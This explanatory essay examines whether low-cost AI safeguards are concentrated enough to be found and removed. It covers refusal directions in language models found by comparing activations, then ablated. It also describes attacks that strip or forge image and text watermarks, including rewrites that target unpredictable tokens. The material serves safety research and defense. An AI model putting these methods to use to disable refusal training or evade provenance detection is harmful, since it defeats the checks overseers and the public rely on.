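# Do cheap, concentrated AI safeguards make themselves easy to find and remove?

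## Safeguards, their cost and what it takes to find them

A safeguard is any feature that developers add to an AI model or its output to prevent or reveal misuse. For example, they may train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon, or add a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text or images that lets a detector identify them later. Other safeguards deal with backdoors, which are behaviors that someone has planted in a model and that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, uses the word slightly more narrowly, for measures that keep a system from causing harm.

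Safeguards usually make a model slightly worse at something else. A chatbot with refusal training may refuse a harmless request, and a watermark that constrains word choice may make the prose clumsier. Developers can keep these losses small by limiting the safeguard to a few words of the output, a few components, or one direction in the model's internal activity. The question is whether limiting a safeguard in this way also makes it easy to find and remove.

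### Tokens, layers, activations and directions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, using the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token and then picking among the likely ones. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is low after "the capital of France is" and high after "my favourite city is".

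A language model turns its input into a prediction through a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" after "mud" and "fish" comes to stand for the side of a river. A second part of the layer then processes each token's list separately. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, and each entry in it is the output of one neuron. The model computes new activations for every input, but its weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms what it receives, change only when someone trains the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and developers use it to teach a trained model to refuse.

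An activation with thousands of entries is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed line through that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models use directions to store many of the concepts that people would recognise. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives sentiment, grammatical number and harmfulness as examples. An activation's position along the line measures how strongly the concept is present, and moving the activation along the line changes what the model does. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Text about the bridge produced a high value along this direction in several languages. When researchers set the value to ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text claiming to be the bridge.

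How small a safeguard is depends on whether you count directions or neurons. A layer seems to hold far more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly, so a single neuron may take part in dozens or hundreds of concepts. Beckmann and Queloz call this a working hypothesis that may turn out to be wrong. If it holds, a safeguard can depend on one direction while most neurons in the layer contribute to that direction.

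### Quality cost, and a change that costs nothing

Quality cost is whatever a safeguard takes away from ordinary use. Depending on the safeguard, researchers measure it in benchmark points, in the quality of the text, or in harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. For safety training the usual name is "alignment tax", which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define as a subtraction. If $\Phi$ is a model's score on a set of general tests, then

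$$\text{tax} = \Phi(\text{model before safety training}) - \Phi(\text{model after}).$$

They attribute part of the capability loss to interference, because the weight changes that teach refusal overlap with those that support earlier skills. But they also list poor data, badly specified objectives, miscalibrated refusals, optimizer settings and overly sensitive benchmarks, so a measured loss does not always come from the safeguard itself.

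Developers commonly hold the tax down by mixing ordinary data back into the training, or by penalising the model for drifting away from its original outputs. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, go further and look only for changes that have no effect on ordinary inputs. Write $W$ for the weights of one step inside a layer, $K$ for the activations that ordinary tasks feed into it, and $\Delta$ for the change that safety training makes. If $\Delta K = 0$, then

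$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK,$$

and that step's output on those tasks is exactly what it was before.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the appeal. A layer with weights (2, 0) receives two numbers and returns twice the first, ignoring the second. The model refuses whenever the result exceeds 12. Three ordinary requests produce the activations (1, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 0), which give 2, 6 and 10. A harmful request produces (3, 4), which gives 6, so the model answers it.

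The developer could raise the first weight from 2 to 5. The harmful request would then score 15 and the model would refuse it, but the ordinary requests would score 5, 15 and 25, and the model would also refuse two of them. Alternatively, the developer could raise the second weight from 0 to 2. The harmful request would then score 14, while the ordinary requests would still score 2, 6 and 10. Anyone responsible for the benchmark scores will choose to raise the second weight.

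The free option exists only because ordinary requests leave the second number at zero. In real models, ordinary requests rarely leave a direction completely unused, so Niu and colleagues have to set a threshold below which they treat a direction as unused. The guarantee also covers only the ordinary tasks the developer sampled for $K$.

### What the attacker holds

How much of this an attacker can see depends on their access to the model. With open weights, anyone can download, inspect and change the model's parameters. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use the term white-box access for access to weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would alter the output), along with the ability to fine-tune. An attacker with this access can read every number in the toy example. They can also use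 ablation, which means removing a component or direction and seeing which behaviors disappear. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that users of an open model can switch off any filter outside it, no provider can monitor them centrally, and no one can recall the copies.

A query interface gives an attacker much less access. The user sends inputs and receives outputs, and the provider can filter them, limit their rate, watch for misuse and close the account. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes interfaces that return probabilities from those that return only the final answer. The probabilities carry much more information. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without handing over its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a separate level of access. An attacker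 with a plain query interface can learn which inputs trigger a safeguard, but not directly which components implement it. They may not need to know this if they can find a wording that doesn't trigger the safeguard. They may also be able to study a similar open model and apply what they learn.

The third kind of attacker has only a piece of output, such as an image or an essay that may carry a watermark, and no access to the generator. This attacker can't ablate the model but can edit the output, and success depends on whether the watermark sits in pixels or words that can change without spoiling the piece. The safeguard's location is therefore a place in the output for this attacker, but a place in the model for someone with the weights.

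### Three claims in one

The suspicion that cheap safeguards are easy to undo bundles together three claims:

1. Pressure for a low quality cost makes a safeguard concentrated, meaning that its effect depends on a small share of tokens, components or directions.
2. Concentration lets an attacker locate the safeguard.
3. An attacker who has located the safeguard can remove it cheaply, with little loss to the model's other abilities.

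Any of these can fail while the others hold. The condition $\Delta K = 0$ means the change has no effect on ordinary activations, but it doesn't limit how many weights change. If the toy layer's two inputs were mixtures of the original two numbers, the same change would alter both weights and still have no effect on ordinary activations. Developers also don't usually choose where in the model a safeguard is placed. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, observe that training objectives specify how a model should answer but not how refusal should be organised inside it.

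A concentrated safeguard can still be hard to find. A handful of weights among billions is difficult to locate without knowing what activates them, as when someone searches for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Even once the safeguard is found, its weights may also serve other functions, in which case removing them damages the model.

### Finding a safeguard by comparison

A safeguard inside the model that acts on some inputs and leaves others alone has to register the difference somewhere. So the natural way to look for it is to run the model on both groups of inputs and compare. For refusal, the simplest comparison is a subtraction of averages, which Coalson and Hong write in essence as

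$$r = \text{mean}(\text{activations on harmful requests}) - \text{mean}(\text{activations on harmless requests}),$$

taken at one layer and one token position. The result is the refusal direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the same subtraction as a way to estimate the direction of any concept, given examples with and without it.

In the toy example, the ordinary activations average (3, 0) and the harmful one is (3, 4). The difference, (0, 4), is entirely in the second number, where the developer put the safeguard. An attacker who sets that number to zero lowers the harmful request's score from 14 to 6, and the model answers it. The ordinary requests still score 2, 6 and 10.

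Real prompts also differ in topic, length and tone, and those differences average out only if the two groups are otherwise alike. A direction found this way might therefore track violent vocabulary instead of refusal. Researchers test for this by changing the activations, and Coalson and Hong describe two such checks. Adding the direction to the activations of a harmless request should make the model refuse, and removing it from those of a harmful request should stop the model from refusing.

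The attacker's comparison closely resembles the developer's training recipe. Coalson and Hong's training objective has one term that rewards refusal on harmful prompts and another that preserves quality by penalising any departure from the original model's answers on harmless ones. Together, the two terms train the model to respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, which is the same difference an attacker will later measure. This seems a better reason than smallness alone to expect safeguards that preserve quality to be findable, because it would apply even to a safeguard that involved a great many neurons.

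Suppose one safeguard shifts a single neuron by 4 whenever it acts, and another shifts each of 100 neurons by 0.4. An attacker who inspects neurons one at a time could easily miss the second. But as vectors, both shifts have the same length, since $\sqrt{100 \times 0.4^2} = 4$, and an attacker who compares whole activations over enough examples can recover either.

Comparison also works on weights, neurons and whole layers. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that score each weight or neuron by how much it contributes to the model's handling of harmful queries. These methods repeat the scoring on ordinary queries and exclude the parts that matter for everyday use, leaving those that serve safety alone. The paper sets three requirements for such a "safety region": changing it should change how safely the model behaves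 (reliability), the change should leave other abilities intact (locality), and different sets of harmful queries should lead to the same region (convergent identifiability).

This research is meant for defense. A developer who knew which region of a model contained a safeguard could freeze that region while customers fine-tune the rest. An attacker could use the same knowledge, but needs less of it. If ten sets of queries lead to ten different regions, the developer doesn't know which one to protect, while an attacker needs only one whose removal disables the safeguard.

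### Small is not the same as separable

A safeguard is separable if an attacker can remove it with little loss to the model's other abilities. A concentrated safeguard, which occupies little of the model, may not be separable, because the few weights it uses can also be essential to grammar. Separability alone might therefore explain why safeguards are easy to remove, with their small size being incidental.

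Two kinds of safeguard would help show whether size or separability makes a safeguard easy to remove. The first is small but shares its parts with useful abilities. It should be easy to remove if size is what matters, but not if separability is. The second involves a large part of the model but shares little with anything else. An attacker would have no compact target but might still undo it by fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights at once and does not require knowing where the safeguard is.

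Researchers disagree about whether safety can be separated from a language model's other abilities. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue that no set of directions, in the weights or in the activations, encodes safety without also affecting performance, and that safety is entangled with general learning. *SafeSeek* (2026) argues instead that the circuits behind safe behavior are sparse and separate from those behind useful abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues study the main directions of change that training leaves in the weights, whereas *SafeSeek* searches for a particular set of components, and a model could have a removable set of safety components without having a distinct safety direction in its weights. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) treats separability as a matter of degree. It measures how much safety overlaps with the model's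 command of the language it is writing in, and uses that overlap to predict the side effects of an intervention.

Deciding such cases takes two measurements. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack, shows whether the safeguard is gone. Scores on ordinary tasks show how much removing it hurt the model's performance. The attack success rate can be misleading on its own. For example, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *INSEP* that a model that replies with gibberish counts as safe if the only test is whether it gave harmful help.

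### Redundancy, entanglement and concealment

Defenders who accept some version of the argument have three remedies open to them, each aimed at a different part of it.

A safeguard is redundant if several parts of the model can each carry it out, so that losing one does not disable it. Coalson and Hong call a refusal mechanism "fail-open" if suppressing one feature is enough to make the model comply, however many other features are involved, and "fail-closed" if the remaining features still produce a refusal. Filters outside the model also add redundancy, but only when the provider runs the model, because anyone who has open weights can run the model without them.

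Entanglement makes the safeguard share parts with useful abilities, so that removing it damages them. But the same sharing can mean that adding the safeguard damages them too. If ordinary requests had used the second number in the toy layer, the developer could not have changed its weight without affecting those requests. The protection also depends on how crude the removal is. Setting the shared number to zero would harm ordinary requests, but an attacker who could reverse the developer's exact change to the weight would get the original model back, including its useful abilities.

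Concealment makes a safeguard hard to locate without moving it. Brugere and colleagues try to conceal refusal by training a model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction an attacker would find by subtracting averages. The model must still distinguish the two groups to refuse one and answer the other, so some trace of the difference has to remain in a form that this comparison does not detect. An attacker might find it with a different comparison.

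## Image watermarks and hidden messages placed where changes do not show

Steganography means hiding a message in an ordinary-looking file, such as a photograph, so that nobody except the recipient suspects it is there. The simplest method raises or lowers the brightness of some pixels by one level out of 256, which no viewer would notice. A detector, usually a program trained on many altered and unaltered images, checks for hidden messages by looking for the statistical traces of those changes.

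A hidden message fails once someone can tell that it exists, but a watermark can still work when people know about it, as long as nobody can remove it. Research on hidden messages (steganography) is therefore good evidence on whether placing changes where they do not show makes them easy to find, but much weaker evidence on whether it makes them easy to remove.

### Cheap pixels

Changing a pixel by one brightness level is easier to detect in a clear sky than in grass. Neighbouring sky pixels are nearly equal, so a detector can predict each one from its neighbours and notice small deviations. Content-adaptive steganography therefore gives every pixel a distortion score and makes most changes where the score is lowest. Holub and colleagues (2014) describe two ways to set the scores. HUGO compares the statistics of pixel differences before and after a change, and gives the change a lower score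 if it affects rare patterns, which tend to occur in complex parts of the image. WOW uses filters that measure how the image varies in different directions.

If pixel $i$ has cost $\rho_i$, a common rule is to change it with probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{-\lambda \rho_i}}{1 + e^{-\lambda \rho_i}},$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the length of the message. Suppose a grass pixel costs 1 and a sky pixel costs 10. For a short message, with $\lambda = 1$, the program changes about 27% of the grass pixels and fewer than one in 20,000 sky pixels. A longer message needs more changes, which means a smaller $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the figures are about 48% and 27%, so much of the message now sits in the sky.

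### A detector that computes the same costs

Security researchers usually assume that the opponent knows the method and lacks only the secret key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Under this assumption, the detector can also calculate how detectable a change to each pixel would be. It has only the altered image, but changing pixels by one level barely affects the texture, so its values are close to the sender's. These values give the probability that each pixel was changed, which the field calls the selection channel. The detector still can't tell which pixels the sender changed, because that also depends on the key and the message.

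It isn't obvious that knowing where changes are likely should help a detector. In a picture with a million pixels, 100,000 of them in textured areas, a message might change 10,000 pixels, nearly all in the texture. That is 1% of the whole picture but about 10% of the textured areas. A detector that concentrates on the texture therefore finds traces about ten times as dense, but against the noisiest background in the picture. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Content-Adaptive Steganography* (Schöttle and Böhme, 2012) quotes a 2011 paper in which Jessica Fridrich and colleagues saw no apparent weakness in giving the detector these probabilities.

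Three years later, Fridrich and other researchers found the opposite. In *Selection-channel-aware rich model for Steganalysis of digital images*, Denemark, Sedighi and colleagues (2014) modified a popular detector to take the selection channel into account and tested it on three of the best content-adaptive schemes of the time. Even imprecise knowledge of the probabilities could make detection substantially more accurate than ignoring them. The schemes that adapted most strongly to the content also seemed more vulnerable than those that spread their changes more evenly.

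This compares two detectors, so it doesn't show whether the senders would have done better to ignore the content and pick pixels uniformly at random. Johnson, Schöttle and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Steganography and Steganalysis with Fixed-Size Embedding*, recall an early scheme that became easier to detect than uniform random placement once the detector used the scheme's placement rule.

Designers still placed changes where they show least. *Steganalysis Features for Content-Adaptive JPEG Steganography* describes all modern schemes for digital images as content-adaptive, and reports that the most accurate detectors of its day used the selection channel, meaning the probability of a change at each place in the image. The designers of S-UNIWARD had suspected that an irregularity in these probabilities might expose their scheme, although the best general-purpose detectors found no weakness.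 In *Further study on the security of S-UNIWARD*, Denemark, Fridrich and Holub (2014) estimated the probabilities from altered images and used them to attack the scheme successfully. Adjusting one constant in the cost function prevented the attack.

### Randomising between two places

If the detector knows where changes show least, the sender might do better to sometimes make changes where they show more. Schöttle and Böhme calculate how often the sender should do this, using a game between a sender, Alice, and a detector, Eve. Alice chooses one of two places in an image to change. Eve then receives either the original or the altered image, with equal probability, inspects one of the two places and guesses which image she has.

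If Eve inspects the wrong place, she can only guess at random and is wrong half the time. If she inspects the right place, her error rate falls to $1/2 - m$, where $m$ measures how predictable that place normally is. The better hiding place has the smaller value, $m_0$, and the worse one has $m_1$.

No fixed choice is stable. If Alice always uses the better place, Eve will always inspect it, so Alice should move to the worse place. Eve would follow her there, and Alice should then move back. The solution is for Alice to randomise so that Eve gains equally from inspecting either place. If Alice uses the better place with probability $a$, this requires

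$$a\,m_0 = (1-a)\,m_1, \quad\text{so}\quad a = \frac{m_1}{m_0 + m_1}.$$

With $m_0 = 0.05$ and $m_1 = 0.15$, Alice should use the better place 75% of the time, and Eve is then wrong in 46.25% of cases. If Alice always used the better place, Eve would be wrong in 45% of cases. If Alice tossed a fair coin to choose, Eve would inspect only the worse place and be wrong in 42.5%. In this example, randomising in the right proportion helps Alice only slightly, and using both places equally often is worse for her than always using the better one.

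The model is deliberately simple. It has only two positions with independent contents, and Eve can rank them perfectly but inspect only one. Schöttle and Böhme later allowed for a detector that recovers the ranking imperfectly. Johnson and colleagues removed the most artificial restriction, which was that Eve could inspect only one position. Their Eve has unlimited computing power and examines every position in a sequence of any length. She also knows the probabilities with which Alice picks positions, but not which ones Alice picked. Under fairly general conditions, it is still a mistake for Alice to use only the least predictable positions. The exact solution is impractical to compute for images of realistic size, so the result is more useful as an argument against a fixed rule than as a way to find a better one.

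### When the opponent wants to remove the mark

The same reasoning applies to a watermark, with a remover in place of Eve. Suppose a developer can put a mark in place A, at a quality cost of 1, or in place B, at a quality cost of 3. Losing the mark costs a further 10. The remover knows both places but can clear only one of them. The developer's total loss is then:

| | Remover clears A | Remover clears B |
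|---|---:|---:|
| **Developer marks A** | 11 | 1 |
| **Developer marks B** | 3 | 13 |

A developer who looks only at quality will always mark A. The remover will learn this and always clear A, so the developer will lose 11. If leaving the image unmarked also means a loss of 10, the developer would do better not to mark it.

Suppose the developer chooses A half the time. If the remover clears A, the developer loses either 11 or 3, an average of 7. If the remover clears B, the developer loses either 1 or 13, which also averages 7. The remover's best reply is to clear A 60% of the time. The developer then loses an average of $0.6 \times 11 + 0.4 \times 1 = 7$ by marking A and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 13 = 7$ by marking B, so the developer can't gain by favouring either place.

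All of this depends on the remover not knowing which place the developer picked for a given image. If that leaks, the remover clears the right place every time, and the developer loses 11 or 13 with equal probability, for an average of 12. That is worse than always using A, because half the time the developer takes the larger loss and gets no protection in return. Keeping the choice secret is also harder for a watermark than for a private message, because the detector that checks the images needs the secret too, and a detector that anyone can query may reveal some of it.

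Marking both places lowers quality by 4, and the mark survives because the remover can clear only one. In this example, this redundancy works better than randomising and needs no secrecy. But if the remover can clear both places, the developer loses 14, the worst result in the example. The example also assumes that clearing a place does the remover no harm. If each clearing visibly damaged the picture, a remover able to clear both places might not want to.

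### Marks in the parts that people see

In 1997 Ingemar Cox and colleagues proposed a watermark designed so that removing it would damage the image. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, or frequencies, which range from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. A mark in frequencies that nobody notices barely changes the picture, but anyone can discard those frequencies without spoiling it, and ordinary compression may do so by accident. The patent for their method, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, instead describes putting the watermark in the frequencies that matter most to perception. The method spreads the mark over many of them, so each needs to change only slightly.

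Suppose there are 10,000 such components, and each naturally varies by about 10 around its expected value. The developer moves each one up or down by 1, following a secret list of directions. A shift of 1 is too small to notice in any single component. But a detector with the list can add up all the deviations, counting each as positive if it goes in the listed direction and negative otherwise. The mark contributes 10,000 to the total, while the natural variation mostly cancels out and contributes about $10 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1{,}000$, a tenth as much.

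A remover who wipes out half the components loses half of what makes up the picture, yet the mark is still about seven times the background. Adding random noise would ruin the picture well before it brought the mark down to twice the background, which takes a shift of about 49 in each component, nearly five times its natural variation.

This combines redundancy with entanglement, since the mark occupies many places that all matter to the picture. It still depends on keeping the list secret, because anyone who obtained it could subtract the mark exactly and recover the original image.

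Whenever a watermark is invisible, the unmarked original looks just as good as the marked picture. Someone removing the watermark doesn't have to recover the original, because any convincing picture without the mark will do. Blurring and compression are poor ways to find one. An image generator is much better suited, since it can redraw the whole picture with slightly different details.

### How well current image watermarks hold up

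Google's watermark for AI-generated images is probably the best-documented one in wide use. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, report that it has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A trained model adds the mark after the image is finished, so the same system works with any generator. The designers use mainly human raters to measure how much the mark reduces image quality, for example by comparing how often raters notice artifacts in images with and without it. They describe a trade-off between quality, robustness and the amount of information the mark carries, and note that robustness would be trivial to achieve if the mark could be visible.

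Gowal and colleagues call a watermark robust if it survives everyday changes, such as compression or simple geometric edits. They tested a version of the system available to partners on a wide range of these changes, and it did better than the other methods they compared. They treat resistance to deliberate attacks separately, as security. They say that perfect security is impossible, and they try to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. One measure they mention is limiting how often anyone can query the detector.

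Such attacks now take few resources. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a removal method on nine watermarking schemes of three kinds. The first kind adds the mark to a finished image, as SynthID-Image does. The second retrains part of the generator so that everything it produces carries the mark. The third hides the mark in the random noise that a diffusion model turns into a picture step by step, so the mark influences the whole picture from the beginning rather than only a few pixels where changes do not show.

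The attackers needed only the marked images and a public image generator of a similar type. They had no access to the watermarking system or its detector, and did not know which scheme had been used. After the attack, a detector read 53.14% of the hidden message's bits correctly on average, when guessing would give 50%. Cao and colleagues report no perceptible damage to the images. A faster version of the attack takes half a second per image. The method also removed SynthID-Image's mark every time.

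The placement of a watermark mattered more against earlier attacks. According to Cao and colleagues, one attack that works on pixels fails against marks in the starting noise, while another removes those marks but tends to shift objects in the picture. Their own method weakens the statistical link between a finished picture and the noise that could have produced it, while keeping the content the same. Because this method does not search for the mark in any particular place, an attacker may not need to locate a watermark, and spreading it out would then be much less of an obstacle. Cao and colleagues suggest a partial defense, a second detector for images altered by their attack, which could show that someone had tampered with a picture even after the watermark was gone.

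In *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026) tested four watermarks for generators that build an image from a sequence of visual tokens, much as a language model writes text. Three of the four closely follow a method for text and make the generator favour certain tokens. The detector must work out from the finished image exactly which tokens the generator chose, and a slight change to the image can turn one token into a similar one. The researchers could remove these marks with limited loss of quality, without the generator or the secret key. Even ordinary compression, added noise or geometric changes could interfere with detection.

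The fourth scheme, BitMark, resisted removal. It makes small changes to the bits from which its generator builds the image, at every scale from coarse to fine. By default it applies the same rule each time, making alternating zeros and ones more common. This regularity makes the mark easy to find. When Müller and colleagues averaged 5,000 marked images, a repeating pattern appeared that BitMark's own detector identified as a watermark. But subtracting the pattern from a marked image damaged the picture and didn't weaken the mark enough to escape detection.

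Knowing the pattern was more useful for forgery. The researchers added a similar pattern to real photographs, with little visible change, and the detector classified them as AI-generated. They had to query the detector to find patterns that worked, but could then forge as many images as they liked without it. BitMark is meant to help companies keep AI-generated images out of their training data, so a photographer who didn't want a company to train on their work could add the forged mark to have it excluded.

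## Text watermarks carried by the least predictable words

Text has nothing like pixels, which can change slightly without anyone noticing, so a text watermark usually works through the choice of words. The best-known design, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), makes a model favour certain tokens, as most of the image-token watermarks in the previous section do.

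### The green list

Before the model picks each token, the watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into two random-looking lists, green and red, each holding half the tokens in the simplest setting. It then adds a fixed bias, $\delta$, to the model's score for every green token. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to total 1, so the bias multiplies each green token's weight by $e^\delta$ before the rescaling.

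A person writing without the key will use green tokens about half the time. The detector has the key, so it can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, $G$, in a text of $T$ tokens. It then computes

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}.$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text, so $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the value expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. The detector doesn't need the model, so it takes little compute to run.

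The bias is not stored in the model's weights, so people who run a model themselves can usually switch such a watermark off (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026, *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*). The watermark is therefore mainly useful when a provider runs the model, and the relevant attacker has only the finished text.

### Why the signal gathers at unpredictable tokens

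If the green tokens together have probability $p$ before the bias, afterwards they have

$$\frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{p\,e^{\delta} + 1 - p}.$$

With a bias of 2, $e^\delta$ is about 7.4. Where the model is evenly split between a green word and a red one, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. But where the green word starts at 1%, its chance rises only to 7%, and the model still nearly always writes the red word.

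If the model is 99% sure of the next word, it will usually write that word whether the key makes it green or red. The two colors are equally likely, so the word it writes is green about 53% of the time, hardly more than chance.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues turn this into a general bound. They measure how spread out the model's probabilities $p_k$ are with a quantity called spike entropy, which for these settings is approximately

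$$S = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + 0.76\,p_k}.$$

$S$ equals 0.57 when the model is certain of one token and approaches 1 when the model is split evenly among very many. The expected share of green tokens is at least 0.88 times the average of $S$ over the text, so this minimum rises from 50% for completely predictable text to 88% for completely unpredictable text.

The bound was tested on news-like passages of 200 tokens from a small 2022 model. Their average spike entropy was 0.807. At that level, the bound guarantees an average of at least 142 green tokens, and the actual average was about 160. The detector caught 98.4% of the passages, including all of the least predictable three quarters. The passages it missed were mostly predictable text, such as a sports quotation that the model had reproduced from memory.

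The same property keeps the loss of quality small. The bias hardly changes the choice of a word that the model is sure of, and where many words are equally likely, favouring half of them does no harm. Quality suffers in the cases in between. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that bans red tokens altogether. It marks every token, including the predictable ones, but half the time it would stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". In terms of the two-place game for images, the strict rule also uses the place where a watermark does more damage to quality.

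### What rewording does to the score

A 200-token text might have 80 unpredictable tokens, of which 88% are green, and 120 tokens so predictable that only half are green. The expected green count is $0.88 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 120 = 130.4$. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the score is 4.3 and the detector flags the text.

Now suppose someone without the key rewords 80 of the 200 tokens, so that each new word is green half the time.

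| Tokens reworded | Expected green tokens | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 130.4 | 4.3 |
| A random 80 | 118.2 | 2.6 |
| The 80 unpredictable ones | 100 | 0 |

A random selection includes only 32 of the 80 tokens that carry the mark. The other 48 still contribute to the score, but it falls below the threshold. In a text of 1,000 tokens with the same mix, the score would start at 9.6. Rewording a random 40% would leave 5.8, still enough for detection, while rewording the unpredictable 40% would again leave nothing. A longer text therefore gives some protection against scattered edits, but none against edits that target the unpredictable words.

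These figures hold when each token's colour is independent of its neighbours, as in a variant called Unigram, which uses one fixed green list. In the original scheme, the previous token helps determine the list, so changing one word also re-colours the next. Random rewording then weakens the watermark more, and would bring the shorter text down to about 1.5 and the longer one to about 3.5.

Unpredictable words are also often easy to replace. If the model was equally likely to write "big" or "large", an editor can probably swap one for the other. By contrast, Cox and colleagues' image watermark sits where changes spoil the picture. But some words look interchangeable only to someone who hasn't seen the prompt. If the user asked for a report about a meeting on 14 May, the model could predict the date, but someone who sees only the report could not. An editor who changes every surprising word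 will therefore remove facts along with the watermark.

### Marking only selected tokens

Computer code is hard to watermark with a green list because so much of it is predictable and one wrong token can break a program. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model's most likely token was "sum", the correct choice. But "sum" was a red token, so the bias toward green tokens led the model to write "mean" instead, and the program failed.

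Their scheme, SWEET, applies the bias only where entropy exceeds a threshold, and the detector counts only those tokens. In the 200-token example, an average of 40 of the 80 unpredictable tokens would be green without a watermark, and 70.4 with one. Counting only those 80 would raise the score from 4.3 to 6.8, because the other 120 add noise and almost no signal. If the threshold is too high, too few tokens remain and the score falls again.

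Lee and colleagues compared SWEET with the ordinary green list on three sets of Python problems. They tuned each scheme to produce as much working code as possible while keeping overall detection accuracy above a fixed level.

| | HumanEval | MBPP | DS-1000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Problems solved, no watermark** | 33.4% | 37.8% | 26.3% |
| **Problems solved, green list** | 25.3% | 24.2% | 8.6% |
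| **Problems solved, SWEET** | 32.6% | 33.2% | 18.8% |
| **Marked code detected, green list** | 65% | 72% | 79% |
| **Marked code detected, SWEET** | 84% | 55% | 65% |

The detection rates are for a false-alarm rate below 5% on human-written code. SWEET preserved much more working code on all three sets. Its detection rate was also higher on HumanEval but lower on the other two sets, so part of its advantage in working code on those two may come from a weaker watermark.

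*Less is More* (2024) uses parts of speech instead of entropy to choose which token positions carry the mark, and its detector tests only those positions. This lets it mark a few words strongly and leave the rest of the text unmarked.

A third approach watermarks text in the usual way but gives unpredictable tokens more weight in detection. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calculates how often three detectors would miss a very predictable watermarked text of 200 tokens. At a lowered threshold that wrongly flags 2.3% of human text, the ordinary detector would miss it 84% of the time, SWEET's detector 42% and the paper's own detector 33%. SWEET's detector used only 24 of the 200 tokens. All three calculations assume the same watermarked text, so the watermark is already concentrated even without a selective scheme.

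Selective detection also shows that the watermark's placement isn't secret. The detector chooses which tokens to count by estimating how predictable each one was, and Lee and colleagues found that it could do this without the original prompt and with a smaller model than the one that wrote the code. An outsider with an open model can make similar estimates. As with the selection channel in images, the key hides which words are green but not which positions are likely to carry the mark.

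In the worked example, a selective detector handles random edits better. If it still identifies the same 80 positions after a random 80 tokens are changed, the score falls from 6.8 to 4.1, just above the threshold. If the changes fall on the unpredictable tokens, both detectors give a score of 0.

### How much of the damage comes from placement

In *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that seven watermarking schemes were vulnerable to near-complete removal because they place watermarks in unpredictable tokens. With the strongest version of the attack, 98.8% to 100% of texts evaded detection, depending on the scheme. The attack required neither the key nor access to the detector.

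This doesn't show that placement was responsible, because thorough rewording might remove a watermark from anywhere in a text. In the same tests, asking a general-purpose model to rephrase the text defeated the original green list every time. Against the other six schemes, ordinary rephrasing worked on 59% to 99.8% of texts, depending on the scheme, so a targeted attack could do better against most of them.

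In one comparison, Cheng and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects by keeping the share of words selected for replacement fixed and varying only how they chose the words. At their standard share, they removed the watermark from 96% of texts with targeted selection and 80% with random selection. Targeting raised the success rate by 14 to 28 percentage points across all the shares they tried.

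Placing the watermark in the least predictable words seems to make it easier to remove, but most of the removal success didn't depend on that placement. The comparison covered only one scheme, Unigram, on a sample of 50 prompts, and both versions included some general rephrasing. Predictable words also have few alternatives, so some of the randomly selected words probably stayed the same. Part of the difference in success may therefore reflect how many words changed rather than how much of the watermark they carried.

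By a standard automatic measure, the texts reworded to remove the watermark were more fluent than the watermarked originals. But Cheng and colleagues found that changing more words, which removed the watermark more reliably, also lost more of the text's detail.

### Tying the mark to meaning

To withstand rewording, a watermark could depend on a text's meaning instead of its exact words. Schäfer and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A scheme called SIR uses the meaning of the preceding text to decide which tokens to favour. Paraphrasing that text leaves the preferences nearly the same, so changing one word no longer scrambles the colours of the words after it.

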